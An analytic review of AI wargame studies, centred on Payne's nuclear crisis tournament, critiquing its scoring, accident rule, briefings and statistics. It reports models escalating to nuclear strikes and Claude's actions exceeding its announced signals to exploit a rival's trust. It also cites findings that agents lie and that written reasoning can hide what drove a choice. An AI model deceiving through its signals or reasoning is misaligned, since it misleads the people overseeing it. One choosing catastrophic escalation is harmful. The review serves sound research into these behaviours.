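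Payne has published the code and the full results, so another researcher could calculate the missing rate. A fair comparison would have to match turns by the rival's current level, because a rival at 850 can step down much further than one at 3. The comparison would still be less controlled than an experiment that changes only the rival's last move, because the models tend to make threats when a crisis is already going badly.

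### Nuclear use and the 95% figure

The table shows how many times each model reached each level. The counts are out of 14 because a model's game against itself counts twice.

| Level reached at least once | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signal (125 or above) | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Tactical level (450 or above) | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat to destroy cities (850 or above) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
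| All-out nuclear war (1000) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. The exception must be GPT-5.2's game against itself. At least one side threatened cities in 76% of games.

News coverage has confused the 95% figure because the paper reports it both as the share of games in which at least one side reached the tactical level and as the share in which both sides made a nuclear signal. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats in the headline and opening sentence, then quotes Payne applying it to tactical use. Specialists Panda and Reddie (2026) also misreport it in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, writing that at least one side signalled in 95% of games, when this happened in all 21.

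Twenty games is also an upper limit on actual nuclear use, because the tactical level includes the threats at 850 and 950, which don't involve firing a weapon. It also includes accidents, in which the program replaces a model's move with a higher one. If a model chooses Nuclear Threat (350) and the program raises it by one rung, the result is a tactical strike that the model didn't choose.

Nuclear use was also much rarer per move than per game. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* reports that no model made more than 11% of its moves at 450 or above. An average game lasts about 16 turns, or 32 moves between the two players. If each move had an independent 10% chance of reaching 450 or above, about 97% of games of that length would include at least one such move.

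### Scoring that rewards the higher move

The program keeps a running score called the territory balance. Each turn, the side that made the higher move gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves. A side that gets 5 points ahead wins immediately. If neither side does, the side that is ahead when time runs out wins.

Payne does not give the exact formula, so the table below assumes one point of territory for every 100 points of difference on the hidden scale. It leaves out a bonus for using nuclear weapons against conventional forces. In the table, Beta has chosen all-out conventional war (100).

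| Alpha's move | Change for Alpha if nobody has used a nuclear weapon | Change for Alpha if somebody already has |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Concession (−5) | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| Return to Start Line (0) | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Major Conventional Operations (80) | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Nuclear Threat (350) | +2.50 | +2.50 |
| Limited Nuclear Use (450) | +3.50 | +3.50 |
| Strategic Nuclear Threat (850) | +2.50 | +7.50 |

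Every step up except the threats at 850 and 950 gains Alpha more territory on that turn, whatever Beta does. Those two are exceptions because Payne added a rule to keep threats distinct from nuclear use. Until one side has used a nuclear weapon, the program counts a threat to destroy cities as an ordinary Nuclear Threat. After that, the threat counts in full, and in this example it would win the game outright. A tactical strike therefore takes territory immediately and also makes later threats far more valuable to both sides.

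The rule decided the game between two copies of Claude. One copy, which was 3.95 points behind on turn 5, chose Strategic Nuclear Threat (850) on turn 7 while the other chose Nuclear Threat (350). Tactical strikes had already taken place, so the full gap of 500 counted and the trailing copy won the game. If neither copy had used a nuclear weapon, both moves would have counted as 350 and no territory would have changed hands.

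When both sides choose 450, each loses about 23% of its conventional strength that turn, and when both choose 1000, each loses 70%. But destroyed cities and dead civilians don't lower the score. An all-out strike can also win the game before the rival has another turn. The rival can match it only by also choosing 1000 on the same turn, which ends the game in mutual destruction. Real nuclear deterrence depends heavily on the fear of retaliation after a first strike, but this game allows little such retaliation.

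Payne describes taking territory by nuclear escalation as compellence, but in Schelling's terms it is closer to plain force, because the program transfers the territory automatically and the rival never has to decide to give way.

In about 650 moves, no model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest move they made was Return to Start Line, which they chose 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models may think any concession would ruin their reputation.

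A simpler explanation is that a player gains nothing by conceding in this game. In Fearon's model, both sides gain from a deal because it spares them the losses of war. Payne's players cannot make a deal that ends the crisis, and one side's gain is always the other's loss. A small concession loses slightly more territory than standing still, and surrender loses the game. Return to Start Line is also a bigger step back than its position at zero suggests, because it pulls all forces back to where they stood before the crisis.

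This explanation assumes the models had some idea of how the scoring worked. They did not see the numbers on the ladder, and Payne does not report how much of the territory rule the prompts explained. But they saw the balance and both sides' past moves, so they could have worked out that the higher move usually gained ground. Claude at least understood where the game was heading, since it wrote when the balance was +3.98 that it was "close to total victory".

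### Scenarios that punish backing down

The text that opens each game adds to the pressure. There are seven scenarios, two of which are mirror images of each other.

| Scenario | Deadline | What happens to a side that holds back or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance leadership | none | Allies defect to the rival |
| Power transition (two versions) | none | The declining power faces challenges worldwide, the rising one stays subordinate |
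| Resource race | 15 turns | The side with less territory gets none of the minerals |
| First strike | 15 turns | "Certain destruction" |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | The government falls and its leaders face prison or execution |
| Standoff | 12 turns | A major strategic defeat |

None of these texts describes anything a side could gain by compromising. Making retreat look worse than war can turn Chicken into a prisoner's dilemma, as in the mobilisation game described earlier.

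In the first-strike scenario, which goes furthest, each side is told that the other is about to launch and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Here Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war, on turn 4 against GPT-5.2. In its explanation, Gemini mentioned the closing window for a pre-emptive strike, which comes from the scenario, and its rival's final nuclear warnings over three consecutive turns. We cannot tell from one game whether Gemini would have struck without the warnings.

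### Accidents that only go up

When a model makes a nuclear-level move, the program sometimes replaces it with a move one to three rungs higher. The chance is 5%, 10% or 15%, rising with the assessed risk of miscalculation. The program notifies only the model whose move it changed. These accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games.

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out strikes (1000) were accidents. In one game it chose a final warning (950), which the program raised by one rung. In the other it chose several tactical strikes (725), which the program raised by three. Payne reports this clearly, but elsewhere contrasts Claude's restraint with the behavior of GPT-5.2, which "proved willing to reach 1000".

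The LessWrong post attributes that contrast to luck, which seems largely right. Neither model ever chose all-out war. Claude reached 850 ten times, and an accident of two or three rungs would have turned any of those moves into 1000. If all three sizes of accident are equally likely, Claude had between a 35% and a 71% chance of making those ten moves without one that large.

*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* also objects that accidents only raise moves, and that the published totals include the raised moves. The same problem could affect the response rates. Suppose an accident raises a rival's move from 350 to 725, and the rival chooses 350 again on the next turn. If the rates are based on the program's records of final moves, the rival appears to have backed down, even though it chose 350 both times.

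No model told its rival that a move had been an accident, even though the models were prompted to consider doing so. GPT-5.2 instead treated one of its accidents as a chance to look unpredictable. Explaining an accident might have helped, since GPT-4 forgave a defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma after it was told in the prompt that players make mistakes. But a state that had struck on purpose could also call the strike an accident, so a rival would have little reason to believe the claim.

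Rivals treated accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 noted that Claude had a "consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. That label seems a little harsh, because Claude went further than it had announced in 60 to 70% of its moves above 200. Accidents could not account for so many cases, so a rival that assumed Claude did so deliberately would usually have been right.

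The accidents could also help show whether the models were reacting to each other at all. Chance decides which moves are escalated, so the accidents come close to an experiment that changes only the rival's last move. Among turns on which one side chose the same move at the same assessed risk, a researcher could compare the rival's next move with and without an accident. If the accidents made no difference, the reaction *k* in Richardson's equation would be close to zero. An accident also makes the action differ from the signal, so the comparison would measure the response to a broken promise as well as to a higher move. With 46 accidents, the comparison could probably detect only a strong reaction, but it would be better evidence than the response rates.

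### Did the briefings prime the models?

Payne anticipates the objection that the Cold War briefings primed the models' behavior, and gives three replies. First, some historical background is useful because it lets the models draw on what they know. Second, each model played both Alpha and Beta, and its style stayed much the same on either side. Third, the three models behaved very differently when given the same text, so the text did not determine the outcome.

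Swapping roles addresses only the concern that a model escalates because it identifies Alpha with the United States or Beta with the Soviet Union. Alpha had 34 of the 46 accidents, which Payne attributes to Alpha making more nuclear-level moves. Behaviour therefore depended partly on the role, though Alpha's larger arsenal and its part as the aggressor may explain this better than any historical association.

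The differences between models show that the briefing did not fully determine their behaviour, but it could still have had a large effect. For example, it could have pushed every model 200 points up the ladder and left the differences between them intact, which in Richardson's equation would be a larger *g* for every model. Testing this would require different briefings. Hua and colleagues and Adl and Williams both changed the framing of their simulations, and the results changed a great deal. GPT-5.2's behaviour in this tournament also suggests that framing matters, since its typical peak rose from 175 in scenarios without a deadline to 900 in scenarios with one.

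The models also repeated the briefings in their reasoning. Payne calls Gemini "the madman", partly because it described its unpredictability as a tool. Gemini was at least partly playing the character in its prompt, since Beta's briefing describes its leader as unpredictable, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini used that phrase about itself.

On turn 3 of one game, GPT-5.2 described Gemini's leadership as erratic, given to dramatic gestures and having a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. Payne presents the models' assessments of their rivals as having emerged "organically", but all of these traits are in the intelligence report that Alpha receives before the first move. An agent given such a report has a reason to expect aggression before its rival has done anything.

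Another possible nudge is in the program's public code. In *Shall we play a game?*, a forum thread started by nick238, a commenter quotes a line from the prompt stating that nuclear options "could be important strategic tools" when vital interests are at stake, and that they require careful consideration. Nobody has tested how much this line matters, and if every model read it, neither swapping roles nor comparing models would reveal its effect.

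### What later work has added

Cost is unlikely to prevent such tests. *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, a critical essay on Substack, puts the price of running all 21 games at $26 to $29 in model provider fees. If that is roughly right, repeating the whole tournament a hundred times, with different briefings and scoring rules, would cost about $3,000. The essay also criticises the lack of human players. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrains people from using nuclear weapons, but we don't know how people would have played the same game.

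No one appears to have published a rerun of the tournament with the leading models of late 2026, and neither critique of the study calculates how often unthreatened rivals stepped down. Two later simulations used different scenarios. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports that nuclear use usually stayed limited across hundreds of runs of more concrete scenarios, including a war over Taiwan. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act as two nuclear-armed nations in a long-standing border dispute. They say the source of AI escalation is still unknown.

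## Signals, reputation and deadlines in the nuclear tournament

Payne's response rates pool all pairings and scenarios, which hides how much each model's behaviour varied. In the first-strike scenario, for example, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on GPT-5.2 but stepped back when it played Claude. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in every game with a deadline but rarely in games without one. Payne attributes most of this variation to reputation and time pressure. Both probably mattered, but many comparisons rest on one or two games, and the games with deadlines also had more threatening scenarios.

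### The same model against different rivals

Three pairings played the alliance scenario, in which allies may defect from a side that looks weak.

| Pairing | Highest level either side reached | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 (threat to destroy cities) | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 (nuclear attack on a homeland base) | 19 turns |
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | 125 (nuclear weapons "under consideration") | 40 turns |

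The scenario and the starting forces were the same each time, so the difference comes from the players or from chance. Part of it is that GPT-5.2 was less aggressive than the other two. It may also have reacted to its rival, but only weakly. It peaked at 125 against its copy and at 250 against Claude, which attacked with nuclear weapons and went up to 575. GPT-5.2's peak against Claude was a nuclear test, two rungs further up the ladder than its peak against its copy.

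Gemini's behaviour changed more between opponents. In the first-strike scenario, Claude doubted the intelligence about an imminent attack and opened with Return to Start Line. Gemini de-escalated, and Claude gradually gained the upper hand and won. Gemini's all-out strike on GPT-5.2 came after repeated nuclear warnings. This difference fits the spiral model. But Gemini apparently played Beta against Claude and Alpha against GPT-5.2, so Alpha's larger arsenal and role as the aggressor may also explain it.

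### Two copies of the same model

Payne also argues that credibility can be dangerous. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other's threats as highly credible, moved to the nuclear level by turn 4 and finished their game in seven turns. In Payne's view, each believed the other and escalated with confidence. The other self-play games do not support this explanation.

| Model | Scenario | Credibility on both sides | First nuclear-level move | Length |
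|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Power transition | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | Alliance | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini | Resource race | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The pair with low credibility reached the nuclear level soonest, and the other highly credible pair barely escalated. GPT-5.2's copies never went above 125, so "nuclear-level" here must include signals. Each pair played a different scenario, and only Gemini's had a deadline. With one game per model, we cannot separate the effect of credibility from the effects of the scenario or the model. The Claude game shows that playing a copy of itself does not guarantee a model's restraint.

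### What the models announced and what they did

| Model | Average gap | Action below signal | Action matched signal | Action above signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −8 | 14.8% | 75.3% | 9.9% |
| Claude | +27 | 10.5% | 71.7% | 17.8% |
| Gemini | +14 | 25.8% | 50.0% | 24.2% |

GPT-5.2 usually did what it announced, and when it didn't, it tended to do less. Gemini was much harder to predict. Payne writes that Gemini exceeded its signals at all levels, but it fell short of them slightly more often.

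How closely Claude's actions matched its signals depended on how far the crisis had escalated. They matched 84% of the time below level 200, but 70% of its actions went beyond the signal between levels 200 and 500, and 60% did above 500. Payne interprets this as a strategy of earning trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. One of Claude's explanations in Payne's essay fits this interpretation. Claude writes that its rival probably expects more restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit the mistake.

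Payne's measure of honesty exaggerates the contrast between levels, though. An action counts as matching if it is within 50 points of the signal. Near the bottom of the ladder, the options are about 10 points apart, so a model could announce a formal protest (3), send troops on border incursions (50) and still count as honest. Higher up, a difference of one rung is usually enough for a mismatch. Grouping moves by the level of the action exaggerates the contrast further, because an action that overshoots its signal is more likely to land in a high group. Claude's positive average gap suggests that its actions did tend to exceed its signals. But roughly three-quarters of its 190 or so moves were below 200, so the two higher groups together contain only about 45.

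Rivals saw each signal at the same time as the action, so Claude could not use a mild announcement to lull its rival on the turn of an attack. Mild announcements could only build a record that made later attacks harder to predict. Rivals rated Claude's short-term credibility as high on 51% of turns, compared with 52% for GPT-5.2, although most of Claude's surprises were escalations and most of GPT-5.2's were not.

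Announcements made before a move are a better test of lying. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5 mini agents declare future attacks in a game about military power and a shared environment. Some agents made false declarations even without permission to lie. Permission mainly increased bluffing and diversion rather than direct backstabbing. Declarations lowered the risk of extinction without reducing conflict, so even unreliable announcements may have been useful.

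### How a reputation formed, and why it misled

Each prompt in Payne's game lists the rival's signals and actions from the last five turns, and major betrayals from further back. The design as described carries no memory from one game to the next, so a rival had to learn GPT-5.2's habits again in each game. GPT-5.2's passivity in the open-ended games therefore could not have misled Gemini in the deadline games, though Payne sometimes writes as if it had.

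GPT-5.2's restraint hurt it in the open-ended games. Its actions averaged level 78, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini, and it lost all four games against other models. On turn 13 of the alliance game, it warned Claude of "appropriate measures" while at Nuclear Signaling (125). Claude was already at Limited Nuclear Use (450) and wrote that this was the moment to break its rival's resolve.

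Payne's explanation is that rivals trusted GPT-5.2 to hold back. As evidence, Payne notes that they rated its resolve as highly credible on 51% of turns, more than for any other model. But that figure combines all games. It was 43% in the open-ended games, slightly below Claude's 46%, and 67% in the deadline games. In its comments, Claude described GPT-5.2 as a systematic bluffer rather than as trustworthy. Rivals also had little need to reason about GPT-5.2's intentions, because the scoring rewards the higher move and GPT-5.2 kept choosing lower ones.

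The deadline games contain better examples of misleading reputations. On the last turn of a resource race, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had shown "100% reliability over 5 turns", choosing Major Conventional Operations (80) each time. The prompt shows only five turns of history. Claude forecast the same move again, but GPT-5.2 chose Limited Nuclear Use (450) and won. In a standoff game, Claude forecast a Nuclear Demonstration (250) on turn 11 of 12, and GPT-5.2 went to 850.

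Claude read GPT-5.2's record accurately in the resource race, but none of the five turns in it was the last, so Claude could not tell from them how GPT-5.2 would behave with no later turn to worry about. Knowing when the game would end also changed behaviour in Chupilkin's experiment, where even Sonnet attacked once the prompt gave the number of periods.

### A regime-survival game, turn by turn

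GPT-5.2 played Alpha and Gemini played Beta in a regime-survival game limited to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 was behind on territory near the end.

| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | Move GPT-5.2 chose | Move after the accident rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Nuclear Posturing (175) | Nuclear Posturing (175) | 175 |
| 18 | Nuclear Threat (350) | Major Conventional Operations (80) | 80 |
| 19 | Expanded Nuclear Campaign (725) | Expanded Nuclear Campaign (725) | Strategic Nuclear War (1000) |

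On turn 17, GPT-5.2, playing Alpha, moved tactical nuclear weapons forward, as it had announced. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat but launched a conventional assault. Gemini, playing Beta, had the record of both turns when it forecast turn 19. It cited a pattern of "say-do" gaps, concluded that Alpha was bluffing and predicted all-out conventional war (100). It also claimed that Alpha feared its "95% nuclear superiority". Beta starts with the smaller arsenal, so either earlier nuclear exchanges had destroyed most of Alpha's weapons or Gemini had misread its briefing.

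GPT-5.2 expected the opposite, an expanded nuclear attack by Gemini. It chose several tactical strikes on military targets and called this a "controlled but decisive matching move". The program then raised its move by three rungs, to an attack on the capital and population centres, and GPT-5.2 won. Payne wrongly writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose 1000.

Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation for restraint, but that seems doubtful for this game. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 signaled exactly the move it chose, and only the accident made the actual move different. In the passages Payne quotes, GPT-5.2 cites the territory balance, the approaching last turn and the attack it expected as its reasons, and does not mention surprise.

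We don't know what Gemini did on turn 19, so we cannot tell whether GPT-5.2's forecast was right or whether 725 would have won without the accident. The first-strike game that GPT-5.2 won on turn 5 also ended with an accident, so we cannot tell whether it would have won that one otherwise. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* notes that both games ended immediately. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight deadline games, but without the accidents it might have won as few as four.

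### Forecast errors and mutual misreading

| Model | Forecasts | Average error | Average bias | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 190 | 85 | −6 | 6% |
| Gemini | about 180 | 149 | −55 | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 280 | 97 | +43 | 11% |

A positive bias means rivals went higher than the model had forecast. GPT-5.2's forecasts therefore tended to understate rivals' aggression, while Gemini's tended to overstate it. GPT-5.2's error is the kind that can lead to conflict in Jervis's deterrence model, and Gemini's is the kind that can do so in his spiral model.

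GPT-5.2 probably forecast other models' moves less accurately than its average error suggests. About 80 of its forecasts came from the game against its copy, where neither side went above 125. If those forecasts missed by 20 points on average, the other 200 missed by about 128. If the forecasts from that game had no bias, its bias in games against other models was about +60. Accidents also make rivals look more aggressive than they meant to be, which may add around a dozen points to every model's bias. Payne gives no simple baseline, such as a forecast that the rival will repeat its last move, so it is hard to tell whether any model forecast well.

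Gemini's errors are the most worrying because they ran in both directions. It overestimated its rivals on average, but badly underestimated GPT-5.2 just before losing to it in the regime-survival game. In the first-strike game it lost on turn 5, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but then forecast only a Nuclear Threat (350).

The table does not show misreadings that come true. Suppose two players each expect the other to go 55 points above its last move, and each matches what it expects. Both climb from 125 to 345 in four turns. Every forecast is correct, although neither player would have climbed without its forecast. Forecast errors can therefore be low even in a spiral that starts from mutual fear.

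### Was it the deadline?

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in one of its six appearances in open-ended games (counting its self-play game as two) and in all eight of its appearances in deadline games. Chance alone would produce a split this sharp about three times in a thousand. With a deadline, GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% to 75%, while Claude's fell from 100% to 33%. A change of opponents does not explain this reversal, because GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games against Claude and won all three deadline games against it.

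GPT-5.2 clearly behaved differently in the games with deadlines, but those games used none of the same scenarios as the games without deadlines, so the scenario wording could also explain the change. The first-strike scenario calls for nuclear action, the regime-survival scenario includes the statement that "all options must be considered", and the standoff scenario instructs Alpha to rely on nuclear deterrence. Payne acknowledges the problem and replies that each model's style was consistent across scenarios. This is a weak reply for GPT-5.2, because the change in its style is what needs explaining.

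The resource race is the best evidence for a deadline effect because the scenario text Payne prints does not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 played it twice, peaked between 450 and 725, and won both times. On the last turn against Claude, it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". But the loser in this scenario gets nothing, so the stakes may have mattered as much as the deadline.

The first-strike games are much weaker evidence of deadline pressure. Payne counts them as examples of it, but Gemini struck on turn 4 and GPT-5.2 on turn 5, with at least ten turns left. The warning that the rival was about to launch is a more likely cause.

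Even in the open-ended games, the models knew that play would stop after 40 turns. On turn 40 of a power-transition game, Claude described its position as catastrophic, announced Nuclear Posturing (175) and made a Strategic Nuclear Threat (850). Claude, too, therefore escalated sharply on the last turn, in a game that Payne counts as having no deadline. In the game between two copies of GPT-5.2, one copy was slightly behind on turn 40 but stayed at or below 125. Knowing which turn was the last was evidently not enough to make GPT-5.2 escalate, at least when the scenario did not threaten the loser with ruin.

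A direct test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline. Payne mentions early first-strike rounds with no enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 de-escalated. He also quotes, in a footnote, turn 40 of a resource race that should have ended on turn 15. Neither fits the paper's list of 21 games. If these were extra runs, their results would be more informative about deadlines than most of the tournament.

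### Does the written reasoning explain the moves?

Payne's account of reputations and deadlines depends heavily on what the models wrote. The models wrote their assessments and forecasts before the move, so these cannot be excuses for a move already written down. They could have influenced the move, but the order doesn't show that they did. Each model wrote its private rationale in the same answer as its action, and Payne describes the action as coming first. If the models kept to that order, many of the quoted rationales were written after the chosen action.

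Payne gives some evidence that the models' reasoning and behaviour are connected. For example, Claude explained why it would stop at threats to cities, and then never went further. But in the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often recognised that rivals were taking advantage of its restraint and held back anyway. Its reasoning may have had little effect on its behaviour, or its training may have made it reluctant to escalate regardless of what it concluded.

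Research on models' written reasoning suggests that it can omit what influenced their choices. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that when reasoning models rely on a hint, their written reasoning mentions it less than 20% of the time. A phrase in a briefing could likewise affect a move without appearing in the explanation. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that internal reasoning may be more faithful than visible output, which is what Payne quotes. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, and choosing among 30 moves in a long crisis may well be such a task.

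*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* tests the question in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model played 250 games against five scripted opponents. The experimenters deleted single sentences from its reasoning and measured how its predictions for the later text changed. The model's view of the opponent also tended to shift before its choice did. The reasoning therefore seems to have shaped the moves, at least in part.

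Reasoning did not always improve the model's choices. Against tit-for-tat, its probability of choosing the better move fell from 71% before reasoning to 35% afterwards. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects, treating retaliation that its own defections had helped to cause as evidence that the opponent was inherently hostile. In 95% of the rounds that ended with the wrong identification, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning and then changed its answer.

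A model can also form accurate beliefs about its opponent and fail to act on them. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) estimated three open models' beliefs about their opponents from the models' internal activity. In repeated games with two moves, the best response to those beliefs would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Beliefs the models stated in words showed the same pattern. For the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and play largely closed with two possible moves but reopened with three. These models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, so the gap may be smaller in a design that allows it, such as Payne's.

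Payne's program would make a direct test fairly easy, because it already passes text from one step to the next. An experimenter could stop a game after the forecast, replace "all-out conventional war" with "several nuclear strikes", and let the model choose its move. If the model still chose the same move over many repetitions, its choice did not depend on the forecast.

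## Simulated crises that did not escalate, and the dispute over why models do

In 20 of the 21 games in Payne's tournament, at least one side reached the tactical nuclear level. League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar results when they ran their own crisis game. Their AI players mostly found ways out of the crisis and turned to nuclear weapons only after one side received an explicit goal. In their September 2026 article, they suggest that a game's objectives cause the escalation, rather than the model's disposition.

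### A border dispute with and without a goal

The game's two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, have a long-standing border dispute and start in a military crisis. The players write their moves freely instead of picking them from a list. In the first condition, they also set their own aims, and both sides avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. (Payne's ladder has a similar move at 250, where it counts as nuclear signalling but not nuclear use.) In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

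League and Dawson do not name the models. They mention "just a few runs each" but also call the work a "three-run study", so each condition may have had only one game.

Even so few games are enough to rule out near-universal nuclear use as a feature of every game that language models play. If nuclear use were as likely here as in Payne's tournament, the chance of seeing none in one game from each of the first two conditions would be about 1 in 400.

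The effect of the goal is much less certain. Suppose each condition had three games, all quiet in the second and all nuclear in the third. Even if the goal made no difference, three quiet and three nuclear games would divide completely between the two conditions one time in ten. It is also unclear whether Red kept its tactical weapons in the third condition. If it did, no game shows the goal's effect without them.

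Only Red received the goal, which makes the design more useful than League and Dawson point out. If Blue's instructions stayed the same and did not mention Red's new aim, any change in Blue's behaviour beyond chance would be a reaction to Red's moves. In Richardson's terms, the goal raises *g* for Red, and Blue's moves then reveal *k*. But the article does not report Blue's behaviour separately.

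### One model writing both sides of a war over Taiwan

In the article published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, Leo Keay also describes milder outcomes than Payne's. Keay, a doctoral student at King's College London, reports that a side tends to turn to nuclear weapons when it is about to lose a conventional campaign, not when the state itself is collapsing, and that nuclear use usually stays limited.

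In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, Keay and Peters (2026) explain the method behind the Taiwan simulations. A single model, GPT-5.1, controlled both China and the United States and wrote the whole war, so no agent was responding to a rival. They ran each version of the scenario 100 times, randomly varying such things as the conventional balance, the cohesion of alliances and each side's appetite for risk.

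In the baseline version, the United States used nuclear weapons first in about 5% of runs and China did so in about 15%, so roughly four wars in five stayed conventional. Catastrophic escalation occurred in 2%. In another version, the scenario itself has the United States strike the Chinese invasion force early in the war. China then used nuclear weapons in about a quarter of runs, and 13.7% ended in a general nuclear exchange. (That percentage cannot come from exactly 100 runs, so the paper must have used a different total for it.)

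Keay writes that decisive victories are rare and that stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage are the most common outcomes. The Taiwan results don't fit that description well. China won 32% of the baseline runs and the United States won 21%, while 24% ended in negotiation and 21% in stalemate. With a larger American nuclear arsenal in the region, one side or the other won 54% of the runs. Keay has also simulated a 2035 war involving Russia, so the description may be based partly on those runs.

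Keay adds that human tabletop exercises support the findings. But the model's prompt includes a framework drawn from strategic theory and data from one of those exercises, an October 2025 game with 15 players. Agreement between the model and that exercise is therefore weak confirmation.

Keay and Peters also conclude that the United States may do better to answer a Chinese nuclear strike on Guam with conventional attacks than with nuclear retaliation. Testing this claim about how one side reacts to the other would take at least two agents, because here the same model determines both how the United States responds and how well that response works.

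### Five explanations and the evidence for them

Rivera and colleagues hypothesized in 2024 that models learn to escalate from their training data, and left the idea for others to test. Scholars of international relations write much more about how states escalate than about how they de-escalate, and the models probably trained on that literature.

Panda and Reddie, who doubt that games between models reveal much about people, take the idea further. They argue that the classic works by Schelling, Kahn and Jervis are mostly about threats and resolve. Nuclear powers also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use their weapons, because deterrence depends on rivals believing them. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts are unlikely to reach a model's training data. Panda and Reddie would like strategists to write more about tolerating defeat when the alternative is nuclear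 war.

No study has tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from studies that change the prompt's language, since models learn each language largely from different texts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) asked nine models, each deciding alone, to advise a nuclear-armed state in a game whose earlier rounds were fixed, and varied only the language. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). This fits the explanation, but the difference may also arise because safety training carries over unevenly from one language to another.

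League and Dawson report an anecdote that also fits. In a set of Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seems to have been repeating history instead of responding to events in the game.

Training texts alone cannot explain why models escalate, though. If League and Dawson used the same models throughout, the models in the quiet games had learned from the same texts as those in the nuclear ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 presumably also learned from much of the same material, yet GPT-3.5 was among the most violent models in Rivera and colleagues' study and GPT-4 was among the least. The texts could still matter in combination with a goal, since a model that has to win a nuclear dispute may draw on what strategists have written about winning one.

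League and Dawson themselves point to the objective as the explanation, but they ran only a few games, and an appendix by Rivera and colleagues contains better evidence for it. When Rivera and colleagues removed the nations' goals from the prompt, GPT-3.5 chose significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions, although its average escalation score did not change significantly. Goals may therefore matter most for rare, extreme moves. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 showed no clear change, but they seldom chose such moves even with the goals included.

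Payne's tournament specified the models' goals only in part, though League and Dawson treat it as a game with specified goals. Payne writes that the code never states an ultimate aim, although most scenarios imply one by describing what defeat would bring. This left the models some room to set their own aims. In one game, GPT-5.2's aim was to recover territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment".

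The other difference League and Dawson point to is the fixed list of options, which offers the agent a nuclear strike on every turn and leaves out whatever the designers did not think of, such as joint patrols of a disputed border. But the mix of options on Payne's list does not explain the results. Six of the 30 options are at 450 or above, so a player choosing at random would reach that level on 20% of moves. By the LessWrong count, no model did so on more than 11% of moves, and none chose any of the eight concessions.

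Models do not seem to need a menu of moves to use nuclear weapons either, since League and Dawson appear to have kept free-form moves in their third condition. Free-form moves also require a referee to decide what each one achieves, and a generous referee could make compromise look easy.

Recent models do become harsher when they choose from a list of options, but so do people. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the briefings and options from training simulations for MBA students. In the three simulations with two rounds, every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round. The students' choices also became more severe, so the scenarios or the options probably account for some of the rise. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of cooperation, stability and reducing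 risk, so their stated reasons give little sign that texts about coercion drove the choices.

The scoring rules are a plausible cause of escalation in Payne's game, where the side that escalates further usually gains territory. But they can't explain escalation in general, because GPT-3.5's escalation score more than doubled over two weeks in Rivera and colleagues' game, which has no winner and doesn't reward escalating further than a rival.

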